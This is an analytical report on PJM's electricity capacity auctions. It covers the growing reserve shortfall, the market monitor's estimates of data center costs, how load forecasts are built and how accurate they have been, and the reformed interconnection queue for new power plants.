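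These are accredited megawatts, so they understate how much developers are building. Installed generating capacity inside the region rose by about 1,800 MW between the last two auctions, after subtracting retirements. Since the low point in 2025/2026, it has risen by about 7,200 MW. That increase includes new construction and plants whose owners reopened them or postponed closing them.

Accredited capacity is still the right measure of the shortfall. In the three auctions after the price jump, new plants and upgrades totaled about 3,970 MW, while PJM's requirement rose by 11,563 MW.

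Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy concluded from the July result that the current system brings in neither new capacity nor demand response, and she warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The result supports her conclusion about demand response, which customers can provide without building a power plant.

PJM estimates that a new plant due to start by June 2027 probably applied to connect between 2015 and 2021, before prices rose. If so, the recent auction results mostly reflect what developers planned when capacity was cheap, and are weaker evidence of how much they will eventually build in response to prices above $300.

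### Why the requirement rose by 3,613 MW

The requirement is the forecast peak times a single factor. For 2028/2029, the peak rose by 1,374.5 MW, while higher average ratings lifted the factor from 0.926 to 0.9401. The two effects are:

Higher forecast: 1,374.5 MW × 0.926 = 1,273 MW

Higher factor: 165,953.5 MW × (0.9401 − 0.926) = 2,340 MW

Forecast demand therefore explains about 35% of the increase in the requirement, and the factor explains about 65%. Higher ratings raised both the supply and the requirement, so most of the apparent gain in supply did not narrow the gap.

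The same calculation gives very different answers for other years:

| Delivery year | Change in requirement, MW | From forecast demand, MW | From the factor, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/2027 | +1,655 | +5,112 | −3,457 |
| 2027/2028 | +6,295 | +4,814 | +1,481 |
| 2028/2029 | +3,613 | +1,273 | +2,340 |
| 2029/2030 | +2,699 | +5,605 | −2,905 |

*Parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Over the three auctions from 2025/2026 to 2028/2029, however, the changes in the factor almost canceled out, taking it from 0.9387 to 0.9401. The forecast peak rose by about 12,070 MW, which explains nearly all of the 11,563 MW increase in the requirement.

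Accredited supply, including self-supply but not energy efficiency, grew by just under 4,000 MW over the same period. Part of that growth came from existing wind and solar plants that now had to offer into the auction. The small surplus of 2025/2026 became a shortfall of 6,831 MW mainly because forecast demand grew about three times as fast as supply.

### Supply the auctions can miss

The July 2026 auction counted only the capacity that sellers were willing to commit at the time, so some plants absent from it could still be running by June 2028. Developers don't have to offer planned plants, and can offer them only if they have given PJM binding notice beforehand. A developer unsure of the completion date may prefer to wait. The auction count can also be too high, because a planned plant that sold capacity may finish late or not at all.

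Owners did not offer 22,302.5 MW of the 202,288 MW of installed capacity eligible for 2028/2029, and most of it was committed elsewhere. About 13,800 MW belonged to self-supplying utilities, and PJM counts it toward the requirement. Another 2,334 MW was for export or no longer counted as PJM capacity. Most of the remainder had exemptions or would not be available for the full year.

New supply could also come from outside the base auction. In June 2026, PJM began matching large customers with developers for long-term contracts, often for ten years or more. It has also proposed a backstop auction, a special purchase of new capacity. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would announce the winners on May 10, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026). The results so far include no supply from such a purchase.

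The next base auction, for 2029/2030, is scheduled for December 9, 2026. Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked FERC to postpone it, but PJM wants to go ahead (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). The requirement will be 158,712 MW. In a PJM presentation on the reserve target, Rocha-Garrido (2026) describes 2029/2030 as "tighter" than 2028/2029, mainly because forecast demand is higher.

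The fleet's average rating drops from about 78.3% to 76.7%. If the July sellers and self-supplying utilities committed the same plants again, and those plants' ratings fell by the same proportion as the average, a rough calculation puts their accredited capacity at about 146,000 MW, down from 149,182 MW, and the shortfall at nearly 13,000 MW. New plants would reduce the shortfall, and further retirements would increase it.

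PJM's existing tariff calls for a backstop auction if three base auctions in a row end more than one percentage point below the reserve target. The last two missed by more than five points, so a third miss in December would meet that condition.

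## Recalculated auctions: what prices would have been without data centers

Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's last four base auctions cost $63.6 billion in total. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimates that $29.4 billion of this, or 46.2%, resulted from data centers. PJM never held an auction without data centers, so the monitor has to calculate what the results would have been. It used the same calculations to attribute $11.11 per megawatt-hour of wholesale costs in early 2026 to data centers.

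### How the monitor reruns an auction

The monitor keeps the offers that sellers really made and changes the demand:

1. It subtracts data center demand from PJM's forecast of peak demand.
2. The lower forecast reduces the reliability requirement, which moves PJM's demand curve to the left.
3. The monitor accepts the same offers again, from the cheapest upward, until they meet the new curve.
4. It multiplies the new price by the new quantity and compares the result with what the real auction cost.

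The first step has two versions. One removes all data center demand, and the other removes only the demand PJM expects from new data centers and from growth at existing ones. The second version keeps "embedded" demand, the monitor's term for data center demand already included in the past electricity use that PJM's forecasting model works from. The headline figures, including the $29.4 billion, come from the version that removes all data center demand.

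| Delivery year | Embedded data centers, MW | Expected growth, MW | All data centers, MW | Rest of the forecast peak, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 3,273 | 4,654 | 7,927 | 145,956 |
| 2026/2027 | 4,101 | 7,892 | 11,993 | 147,336 |
| 2027/2028 | 4,053 | 13,018 | 17,071 | 147,508 |
| 2028/2029 | 5,034 | 16,436 | 21,470 | 144,484 |

*The embedded column and the last column are calculated by subtraction.*

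The last column is the best evidence for the monitor's view that data centers caused the growth in demand. Between the first and last of these auctions, PJM's forecast peak rose by about 12,070 MW. The data center portion rose by 13,543 MW, while the rest fell by nearly 1,500 MW. PJM made these forecasts in three different years, so revisions to its method may explain some of the smaller changes.

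### What the reruns found

| Delivery year | Actual cost, $ billion | Cost without data centers, $ billion | Difference, $ billion | Increase due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 174.3% |
| 2026/2027 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 82.1% |
| 2027/2028 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 65.5% |
| 2028/2029 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 62% |
| Total | 63.6 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 86% |

*Differences may not match exactly because of rounding. The costs without data centers and the last two percentages are calculated from the monitor's figures.*

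News reports often give a different percentage for the same result. The $7.3 billion that data centers added to the cost of the 2026/2027 auction is 82.1% of what the auction would have cost without them and 45% of its actual cost.

Expected data center growth accounts for most of the effect. Removing only that growth lowers the cost of the first three auctions by $21.3 billion, according to Utility Dive, while removing all data centers lowers it by $23.1 billion. For 2025/2026, RTO Insider quotes the monitor's finding that forecast data center demand raised the cost by 115%, which works out to about $7.9 billion of the $9.3 billion.

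The monitor's category for data center growth in the 2027/2028 forecast includes growth at existing sites, and some new data centers may have opened between the forecast and the auction. Utility Dive's description of this growth as data centers that haven't been built is therefore slightly too strong. The three auctions cost $47.2 billion in total, so the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) makes a larger mistake when it says that forecasts of unbuilt data centers could add more than $47 billion over three years.

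The association also divides the 2027/2028 increase into 61% from forecast data centers and 4% from existing ones. This split depends on which group the monitor removes first. Removing the forecast data centers first ends the shortage and lowers the price, so removing the existing ones next has little further effect. If the monitor had removed the existing data centers first, the price would have stayed at the cap, because their 4,053 MW account for about 3,750 MW of the requirement, well below the shortfall of 6,517 MW. The 4% is therefore not evidence that existing data centers are harmless and new ones are to blame.

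### Why slightly more capacity cost so much more

Lahvis and colleagues, citing the monitor's analysis, report that data centers raised the cost of the 2026/2027 auction by 82.1% but the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 0.7%. Cost and capacity rose by 174.3% and 1.7% in the 2025/2026 auction, and by 65.5% and 1.0% in the 2027/2028 auction.

The shape of the supply curve explains this. Most existing plants will stay open at a modest price, so their owners offer them cheaply. Once PJM has accepted those offers, it can buy only a few expensive ones before supply runs out. PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025) notes that almost all the year-round capacity offered in that auction was sold.

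Suppose sellers offer 100 MW in a much smaller market. They ask $50 a day or less for each of the first 97 MW, then $100, $200 and $300 for the last three. Customers other than data centers need 98 MW. The price is therefore $100 per MW, everyone who sells gets it, and the total is $9,800 a day.

If data centers then add 2 MW of demand, the price rises to $300 and the total to $30,000. Customers pay about three times as much for 2% more capacity. Only $600 of the increase pays for the extra 2 MW. The other $19,600 goes to the sellers of the original 98 MW, who supply the same amount as before.

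If the data centers need 12 MW instead of 2, there are still only 100 MW for sale. The price rises to the maximum the rules allow, and the auction falls 10 MW short.

Prices change a little less abruptly in the real market because PJM's demand curve slopes, but the result is similar. The 0.7% increase in capacity bought for 2026/2027 was roughly 930 MW, which cost about $110 million for the year at the auction price. Nearly all of the remaining $7.2 billion came from paying a higher price for capacity that PJM would have bought anyway.

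In the example, removing any 2 MW of demand would bring the price back to $100, whether it belonged to data centers or to households, because the auction treats all demand alike. The calculation therefore can't show by itself that data centers, rather than other customers, "caused" the higher price. The monitor reasonably singles out data centers because they are the part of demand that is growing.

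### How the cap and floor affect the estimates

The estimated amount that data centers added to auction costs fell from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion over four auctions, while their forecast demand nearly tripled. The amount fell largely because of price limits that began with the 2026/2027 auction.

The price cap limits the cost of the actual auction, while the price floor limits how far the recalculated cost can fall when removing data centers creates a surplus. Because the cap and floor are about $150 per megawatt-day apart, this comparison can attribute at most about $7.5 billion a year to data centers, however many PJM expects. The $7.3 billion for 2026/2027 is close to that maximum. The monitor's result implies an average price of about $182 per megawatt-day without data centers, just above that year's floor of $177.

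Lahvis and colleagues report that without either limit, data centers would have raised the cost by 278% in 2026/2027 and 283% in 2027/2028. Monitoring Analytics puts the total cost of those auctions, also without the limits, at $19.3 billion and $26.3 billion. These figures imply that data centers would have added about $14 billion in the first year and $19 billion in the second, two to three times the published estimates.

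The monitor expected the limits to expire before the 2028/2029 auction and predicted that the effect of data centers would then rise sharply, according to Utility Dive. Instead, FERC extended the limits, and the monitor's estimate of that effect fell slightly. Because the limits stayed in place, the decline does not show that data centers matter less to the market. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions.

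The price floor partly explains why data centers raised cost by 82.1% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%, because PJM still buys every offer below the floor when supply is plentiful. Without the price limits, data centers would have raised the amount bought by 5.1% in 2026/2027, still far less than the 278% increase in cost.

### Would the shortfall disappear?

The 2028/2029 auction ended 6,831 MW short in accredited capacity, while the monitor's 21,470 MW of data center demand is a forecast of consumption at the peak. To compare them, the demand has to be multiplied by 0.9401, the factor PJM uses to turn its peak forecast into a requirement:

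21,470 MW × 0.9401 = 20,184 MW

Taking that much off the requirement would turn the shortfall into a surplus of about 13,350 MW:

| Demand removed from the 2028/2029 forecast | Reduction in requirement, MW | Result, MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,831 short |
| Embedded data centers only | 4,733 | 2,099 short |
| Expected growth only | 15,452 | 8,620 surplus |
| All data centers | 20,184 | 13,353 surplus |

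The shortfall would disappear if about 7,270 MW of the forecast data center demand, roughly a third, did not materialize. Errors in the forecast could therefore affect the shortfall as much as new power plants.

This test assumes that the factor would stay the same. Without data centers, the riskiest hours might fall at other times, and PJM would rate its plants differently. This could increase or reduce the 13,000 MW surplus, but the effect would have to be very large to eliminate it.

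The surplus would probably also be smaller in practice, because some owners would not keep their plants open at a lower price.

### Offers that would have changed

That last point is also a weakness of the monitor's method. Each rerun uses the offers from an auction that included data centers, and those offers partly reflect high prices in earlier auctions.

After the price jumped in July 2024, the owners of 17 generating units totaling about 1,100 MW withdrew their plans to retire them, according to the American Public Power Association. Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* also finds that retirements have slowed, mostly because of better economics and partly because the grid needed the plants. If data centers had never raised the price, some of these plants would have closed. Supply would then have been tighter than in the monitor's reruns, and removing data centers would have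 saved less money.

This problem affects the 2025/2026 estimate least, because owners made those offers before they had seen a high price. The later estimates are biased, but probably only modestly, since the 1,100 MW is less than a tenth of the surplus that appears when data centers are removed from the 2028/2029 forecast. More closures would no doubt have followed if prices had stayed low for years, but the reruns can't capture that because they recalculate one auction at a time.

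### Who pays the $29.4 billion

The monitor's figure measures charges in the auctions. Customers' extra costs could be lower, partly because some of their suppliers own plants or signed contracts earlier. If regulators make a utility pass on what its plants earn to its customers, those earnings largely offset the higher price the customers pay.

Data centers also pay for capacity. They make up about 13% of the forecast peak for 2028/2029, so if all of them come online and pay in proportion, they will cover about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would pay about $14.3 billion, compared with $10.1 billion in an auction without data centers. Their added cost would therefore be roughly $4.1 billion instead of $6.3 billion.

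Most of the $29.4 billion results from PJM's expectation that data centers will come. If they don't, the other customers have to cover the whole amount.

### Other causes, and the monitor's answer

Data centers caused only part of the increase in capacity market costs, according to Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor. The 2024/2025 auction cost $2.2 billion, and by the monitor's figures the next one would still have cost $5.4 billion without data centers.

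Growth in demand also explains little of PJM's loss of surplus capacity before the first price jump. PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* (2024) shows that the capacity offered beyond the requirement fell from more than 16,000 MW to less than 1,000 MW in one auction. The rise in forecast peak demand that year, from all causes, accounts for only about a fifth of the decline.

PJM's explanation seems to conflict with the monitor's finding that data centers caused $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost because the two use different comparisons. PJM compares one year with the year before, while the monitor compares the real auction with one that has no data centers. Supply was so tight that freeing more than 7,000 MW would have lowered the price a great deal, regardless of what had used up the surplus.

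The monitor has produced large estimates for other causes too. Monitoring Analytics (2024) calculated that two rules had together raised the cost of the same 2025/2026 auction by 53.9%, or $5.1 billion. One exempted some types of plants from offering their capacity, and the other left out plants near Baltimore that PJM was paying to stay open. In another rerun, the monitor found that PJM's new method of rating plants had raised the cost by 49.1%, or about $4.8 billion. Together with the $9.3 billion for data centers, these estimates total more than $19 billion, which exceeds the auction's actual cost of $14.7 billion. The estimates overlap, so they can't be read as separate shares of that cost.

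PJM disputed the monitor's conclusions from those two reruns, but not the results. PJM (2024) replied that the new rules explained less than 20% of the lost surplus. It then reran the auction with changes the monitor had recommended a year earlier, such as excluding demand response and imports. With those changes, the auction would have ended at the maximum price and cost $20.8 billion. PJM meant this as a criticism of the monitor's consistency, but it also shows how much a rerun depends on which rules the analyst changes.

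Others put more weight on supply. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* blames both data center growth and "global supply chain friction". SemiAnalysis' *$12B of US Ratepayers Money Wasted* blames errors in PJM's reliability model. In Ascend Analytics' *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis*, the firm's Brent Nelson argues that growth from other sources would eventually have raised costs just as much, because prices have to rise enough to bring in new plants. On this view, data centers only made the shortage arrive sooner.

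Nelson may be right about the long run, particularly if old plants had kept closing. But PJM's forecast of demand outside data centers did not grow between the 2025/2026 and 2028/2029 auctions, so other demand growth could not have produced these prices by now. A delay of several years would also have saved customers billions of dollars and given developers time to build.

The monitor answers such critics that calling the results "just supply and demand" is misleading. In its June 2025 analysis, summarized by the American Public Power Association, it attributes the tight market "almost entirely" to data centers and argues that growth this fast and uncertain needs its own rules. Monitoring Analytics (2025) proposes making large data centers wait because supply is short.

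The recalculations are strong evidence that PJM's last three auctions would have had enough capacity, at much lower prices, without the data centers in its forecast. Whether PJM should make data centers wait depends on other factors, including how quickly anyone could build plants for them and how much a delay would cost.

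## Load forecasts: how much data center demand is expected, and how reliable the forecasts are

Most of the data centers that the market monitor removed from the auctions do not exist yet. PJM's forecast for the summer of 2028 includes 21,470 MW of data center demand, while utilities reported about 8,170 MW in July 2025. To match the forecast, data center demand would have to grow by about 38% a year for three years.

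Rapid demand growth is new to PJM. In *Near-term relief, long-term discomfort reveal limit to PJM capacity market fixes*, Peevey and Lester (2026) attribute the rise in capacity costs to a change in the outlook. Demand had grown less than 1% a year for nearly a decade, but forecasts since 2022 have projected steep growth.

### The January 2026 forecast

In its latest annual forecast, PJM (2026) expects the summer peak to rise from about 156,400 MW in 2026 to 222,100 MW in 2036. Lahvis and colleagues report PJM's forecast for 2030 as about 183,000 MW.

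The forecast is lower than the previous year's through 2032 and higher after that. PJM cut its forecast for summer 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, but raised its ten-year average growth rate from 3.1% to 3.6%.

Data centers account for only part of the near-term cut to the forecast. The forecast for summer 2026 fell by 0.7% because of large customers, 0.5% because of the economic outlook and 0.1% because of electric vehicles, according to the American Public Power Association. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies interpreted the cuts as delays rather than weaker demand, Utility Dive reported.

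PJM expected peak load to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and it has attributed about 30,000 MW of that growth to data centers. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes how PJM checked its newer forecast against national projections. PJM had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025, and it concluded that the projections support growth of up to about 30,000 MW in its region by 2030. The check provides a useful ceiling but only weak confirmation, because the material PJM reviewed came from consulting firms and the press, which were forecasting the same growth.

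### Winter peaks and round-the-clock demand

Most customers use much less power at night and in mild weather. Data centers hardly vary, and PJM estimates that more than 90% of their demand is continuous. The effect shows up clearly in the forecast:

| | 2026 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer peak, MW | 156,373 | 222,106 | 253,077 |
| Winter peak, MW | 137,670 | 204,650 | 236,693 |
| Average demand, MW | 97,700 | 163,700 | 190,300 |
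| Average as a share of summer peak | 62% | 74% | 75% |

*Winter figures are for the winter that ends in the year shown. Average demand is calculated from PJM's forecast of annual energy use.*

In the forecast, average demand rises by about 66,000 MW between 2026 and 2036, almost exactly as much as the summer peak rises. The forecast therefore treats nearly all of the new demand as running day and night.

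This growth also requires more plants that can run continuously. In the December 2025 auction, the plants PJM classes as base load had less accredited capacity than the lowest hourly demand PJM expected for 2027/2028. PJM says some AI computing may be more flexible than older data center work, but it wants better evidence from the companies.

Winter peaks are forecast to grow 4.0% a year over the next decade, compared with 3.6% for summer peaks. The current winter record is about 143,300 MW, set on January 22, 2025, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). PJM's figures still put the summer peak about 16,000 MW above the winter peak in 2046, so its description of the two as nearly equal by 2040 is an exaggeration. But winter demand can cause a shortage even if it stays below summer demand, because the winter peak often comes around dawn, when solar panels produce little.

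### How PJM builds the forecast

PJM starts with a model of ordinary demand, based on electricity use since 2015, and runs it with 403 weather scenarios drawn from 1994 to 2024. Moody's Analytics supplies the economic forecast, and S&P Global supplies the forecasts for electric vehicles and rooftop solar.

Such a model can't foresee a cluster of data centers in a county that has none, so PJM handles them separately. Mooney (2026), in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, explains the steps:

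1. PJM subtracts existing data centers from past electricity use.
2. It runs the model on what remains.
3. It adds back all data center demand, both existing and expected.

Without the first step, the model would project past data center growth forward, and the third step would count some of that growth again. PJM also publishes a figure that excludes the embedded data centers, so it covers only the demand beyond what the model would have projected from past growth.

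Utilities supply the estimates of future data center demand. PJM has no queue for large customers like the one it has for power plants (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). PJM asks for the estimates in July, reviews them in the fall and publishes its load forecast in January.

For the 2026 forecast, PJM applied stricter tests than before:

- Only projects with a firm commitment, such as a service contract or a construction agreement, could affect the capacity auctions. For most utilities, PJM counted other projects as zero before 2030 and at half their size or less after that.
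- PJM assumed that a data center would use 70% of the power it requested, unless the utility had evidence for another figure.
- It assumed that a data center would take at least 36 months to go from opening to full demand.
- It left out some factories, including an electric vehicle battery plant in Illinois, because the economic forecast already covered them.

Suppose a developer signs a contract for 300 MW and opens the data center in June 2027. PJM would expect it to eventually use 210 MW. If its demand grew evenly to that level over 36 months, the data center would add only 70 MW to the forecast for June 2028.

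Utilities asked PJM to include roughly 60,000 MW of demand for 2030, and PJM accepted 34,000 MW after applying the tests, according to the research firm Modo Energy.

PJM made exceptions. It accepted a higher rate of use for American Electric Power (AEP), which serves much of Ohio and neighboring states, because the company had records to support it. In Virginia, PJM treated Dominion's whole forecast as firm because the utility already had contracts for at least that much demand.

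### What has happened so far

Yearly peaks are a poor test of the data center forecast because they depend heavily on the weather. PJM (2025) forecast a summer 2025 peak of just over 154,000 MW, but demand reached 161,300 MW on June 23, according to the Pennsylvania radio station WDAD. The difference of about 7,000 MW is nearly as large as all the data center demand that utilities reported that summer.

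PJM forecast a peak of about 156,400 MW for 2026. On July 2, during a heat wave, it warned that demand that day could break the 2006 record of 165,563 MW. PJM had also received approval to cut power to data centers and other large customers as a last resort, according to *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026).

Average demand rose by about 3% in early 2026, slower than the 5.3% a year that PJM expects for total energy use over the next decade. But a few months that included a severe winter storm are not enough to show whether the forecast is too high.

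PJM published a more direct test in May 2026. In its first accuracy report on large customers, PJM (2026) compares the demand it had forecast for July 2025 with what utilities later reported:

| Zone | Forecast, MW | Reported, MW | Difference, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +593 |
| AEP (Ohio and neighboring states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | −35 |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +77 |
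| PSE&G (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −34 |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +601 |

*Totals and differences are calculated from PJM's figures.*

Demand in these four zones was about 8% higher than the forecast. The report also shows zero demand in three zones where PJM had forecast a combined 157 MW. It marks all three as having no historical data, so the zeros may only mean that the utilities didn't send figures, not that the data centers failed to open.

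The test has other limits. PJM published the forecast only about six months before July 2025, when many of the data centers were already running. According to *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026), the reported figures come from the utilities themselves, and the forecast figures may include customers other than data centers.

A rough comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. PJM held the 2025/2026 auction in July 2024, using a forecast that included 7,927 MW of data centers. A year later, utilities reported 8,167 MW. The two counts may not cover the same sites, but there is no sign in them that PJM was badly overestimating data center demand at the time.

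Data center growth is moving to zones with shorter records, which makes the forecasts harder to judge. Dominion's zone had 68% of reported data center demand in July 2025, but its share of the forecast falls to 36% by 2030. The share of PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, rises from 1.6% in 2026 to 12.9% in 2030. PPL's zone is one of the three with no historical data, and Dominion's good record is of little help in judging the forecast there.

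### Duplicate and speculative requests

A developer planning one data center can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can connect soonest. Each utility may report the same project to PJM. RTO Insider cites a report that calls this a "low barrier, low cost, low risk strategy". The report quotes a former senior director at Google who said there could be five to ten times more requests than data centers.

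Altoona Mirror's *PA power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) uses the term "ghost projects" for requests that never become data centers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, complained of a data center "land rush" in a letter to PJM's board, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025). It objected that utilities used different standards to decide which projects to report, and that their combined requests exceeded what national forecasts could support.

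These are good reasons to distrust the raw requests, but PJM's forecast is much lower than the total requested. A developer could inflate the part of the forecast that affects the auctions only by making firm commitments to several utilities for the same data center, which costs more than filling out several applications. PJM counted ComEd projects as firm, for example, if they had both a construction commitment and a financial deposit.

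The criticism applies better to PJM's earlier forecasts. RTO Insider notes that PJM barely reduced the utilities' figures for 2025, and the December 2025 auction relied on that year's forecast. When PJM began requiring firm commitments, its near-term forecast fell. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* takes the drop as a sign that the requirement is working. That may be true, but a firm commitment doesn't guarantee that a developer will finish a data center on time, or at all.

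The new rule could also make the forecast too low. PJM says a data center using a gigawatt (1,000 MW) can appear within 12 to 18 months, while other estimates are two to three years. A project with no contract in the fall of 2026 could be using power in 2028 or 2029, but most of PJM's forecast includes no demand from such projects in those years. PJM's 12 to 18 months is hard to reconcile with its assumption that a data center needs at least 36 months to reach full demand. The shorter figure may be the time until a site starts using power, and the longer one the time until it reaches full demand.

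More than 8,000 MW of the data center demand forecast for 2028 already existed in July 2025. Ending the July 2026 shortfall would take a 7,270 MW drop in demand, so more than half of the remaining growth of about 13,300 MW would have to fall through or arrive late. Duplicate requests alone are unlikely to explain an error that large in a forecast limited to firm commitments, although delays could add to it.

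PJM's board has ordered further checks, including a review by the states, an outside review, steps to deal with duplicate requests and more transparency (Bobbio, 2026, *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*). Utilities must now ask their large customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere. They must also provide more detail about each project, including its owner, its location and the status of its land rights and permits (PJM, 2026). These details should make duplicates easier to find, even if some developers don't answer honestly.

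### What a wrong forecast costs

Customers keep paying an auction price even if PJM later lowers the forecast behind it. In January 2026, a month after the auction for 2027/2028, PJM cut its forecast for the summer of 2027 by about 4,000 MW. Utility Dive reported that the cut reduced the shortfall for that year to about 2,600 MW. The auction's $16.4 billion total did not change.

The earlier forecast probably didn't raise the price in that case, because a shortfall of 2,600 MW would still have been large enough to keep the price at the cap. The July 2026 auction had a similar margin. With the same offers, PJM would have had to lower its peak forecast by at least 5,700 MW before the price could fall:

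149,182 MW ÷ 0.99 = 150,689 MW, the highest requirement at which supply reaches 99%

(156,013 MW − 150,689 MW) ÷ 0.9401 ≈ 5,660 MW

A smaller error would have cost customers nothing in that auction. Beyond that point, the demand curve slopes steeply, and each additional megawatt of forecast demand that never materializes could be very expensive. The size of the error therefore matters much more than whether PJM's forecast is somewhat too high.

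Doubts about the forecast also discourage building the plants that would relieve the shortage. If many of the expected data centers never arrive, a new gas plant could open during a surplus, with prices far below the cap. Lahvis and colleagues list uncertain data center growth among the reasons investment in new supply is unattractive. Investors can hold back even if the forecast turns out to be right, and the region would then be short of plants when the data centers arrived.

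PJM also uses the forecast to plan transmission lines. If the forecast is too high, customers may pay for lines they don't need. If PJM overcorrects and sets the forecast too low, it risks buying too little capacity to prevent outages.

### Early signs for the January 2027 forecast

Early signs suggest lower near-term demand. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities had reduced their forecasts for large customers in November. As a result, Jefferies analysts estimated that PJM's proposed backstop auction could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW.

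PJM's original target was almost as large as the shortfall in the July 2026 auction. If PJM set the target to cover that shortfall, the utilities' new figures could eliminate most of it. But 630 MW is the low end of the analysts' estimate of how much capacity PJM might buy, and it doesn't measure how much demand the utilities removed. The reductions could also reflect delayed projects, which would move the demand to later years.

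PJM has hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates for its first independent assessment of data center demand. The firm is looking at AI use and possible limits on growth, including shortages of power and materials. PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page lists the firm's review on the agendas for November 2 and 24, 2026.

PJM plans to publish the new forecast in January, too late for the December 9 base auction that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates want to delay.

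## Interconnection records: how long new power plants wait and how many are built

Developers have proposed far more new capacity than PJM's forecast calls for. By the application deadline of April 27, 2026, they had asked to connect 811 projects totaling 220 gigawatts (GW), according to PJM (2026), well above the region's 2006 demand record of about 165.6 GW. But PJM connected only about 2.1 GW of new capacity in 2025, nearly all of it solar, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At a rating of 10%, that solar capacity adds only about 0.2 GW toward PJM's requirement.

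Most proposed plants never reach operation, and those that do have usually waited years for permission to connect.

### One request at a time

A new plant changes how power flows across the grid and can overload a line many miles away. PJM therefore studies each plant before it connects, and the developer often has to pay for the upgrades the grid needs. Under the old process, PJM took requests in the order they arrived:

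1. The developer applied and took a place in line.
2. PJM made a rough check of whether nearby lines could carry the power.
3. PJM simulated the grid with the plant running, on the assumption that the projects ahead of it would also go ahead, and listed the necessary upgrades.
4. Engineers designed the upgrades and estimated their cost.
5. The developer signed an interconnection agreement or withdrew.

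The assumption about earlier projects caused much of the trouble. Suppose solar farms A, B and C want to use the same power line, in that order. The line has room for A, but B would overload it, so PJM tells B's developer to pay $40 million for a bigger line. C can then connect for free. If B's developer withdraws, nobody is paying for the bigger line, and PJM has to study C again. C's developer now gets the $40 million bill and may withdraw too, which forces PJM to restudy the next project in the queue.

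Developers also had good reason to apply for projects they might never build, because they couldn't know the cost of connecting at a site until PJM had studied it. They could apply at several sites and keep the cheapest. *Interconnection Queues*, an economics paper covering 4,174 requests and 7,492 studies in PJM between 2008 and 2020, finds that waiting in the queue cost little, while each new request could delay the projects behind it. The paper also cites a national estimate that less than a quarter of wind and solar projects that start the process complete it.

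PJM used to study each project individually, but a surge of clean energy projects that began around 2018 overwhelmed that process, according to *PJM Stalled the Clean Energy Transition*, from the industry group Advanced Energy United. *Power Up PJM* (2023), from ACORE, another clean energy group, also calls the old process a major cause of the backlog but puts more of the blame on a lack of new transmission lines. PJM stopped reviewing new applications in 2022. By then, more than 300 GW of projects were stuck, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *As PJM reopens interconnection queue, experts warn damage to Maryland’s clean energy* (2026).

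### Studying plants in groups

FERC approved a new interconnection process in 2022, which PJM calls "first-ready, first-served" and began using in July 2023. A developer now has to show control of the site and put down a deposit before entering. PJM then studies a group of projects together in three phases and divides the cost of grid upgrades among the projects that need them.

After each of the first two phases, developers must decide whether to stay. The deposits grow as the studies proceed, so leaving late costs more than leaving early. PJM then removes the projects that dropped out and recalculates the results for the rest. In 2026, one group had from June 8 to July 7 to decide, and PJM (2026) scheduled the next phase to start on July 8. Withdrawals still force PJM to repeat studies, but it can repeat them at set times for the whole group instead of after every departure.

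PJM first had to clear the old requests. It moved projects with little effect on the grid into a "Fast Lane" and sorted most of the others into two transition groups, the first for requests made between 2018 and 2020 and the second for requests made in 2020 and 2021. New applicants had to wait for the first regular group, which PJM calls Cycle 1.

In 2022, the Organization of PJM States, which represents the states in the region, told FERC that PJM would not start on new requests until 2026 and would then take two years to study them. It called both timelines "too long" but supported PJM's plan as an improvement, according to pv magazine's *All 13 states in PJM grid region call for PJM to make* (2022).

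PJM now promises to finish its studies in one to two years. It studied the first transition group in about 23 months, from January 2024 to December 2025, which is some evidence that it can. But that timeline doesn't appear to include the wait before the studies begin. Applications for Cycle 1 closed in April 2026, and the first study began on September 28. PJM expects to finish in 2028, which would be 20 to 32 months after the application deadline.

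PJM's *New Interconnection Process Reaches Next Milestone* (2023) predicted that projects totaling 72,000 MW would clear the interconnection process by mid-2025. The Fast Lane had produced signed agreements for 18,000 MW by May 2025, and the first transition group ended that December with 14,375 MW, for a total of about 32,000 MW. Much of the shortfall came from developers withdrawing their projects, so PJM's delay accounts for only part of it.

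### How many projects remain

| Group | Developers applied | Started with | Later count | PJM finishes studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
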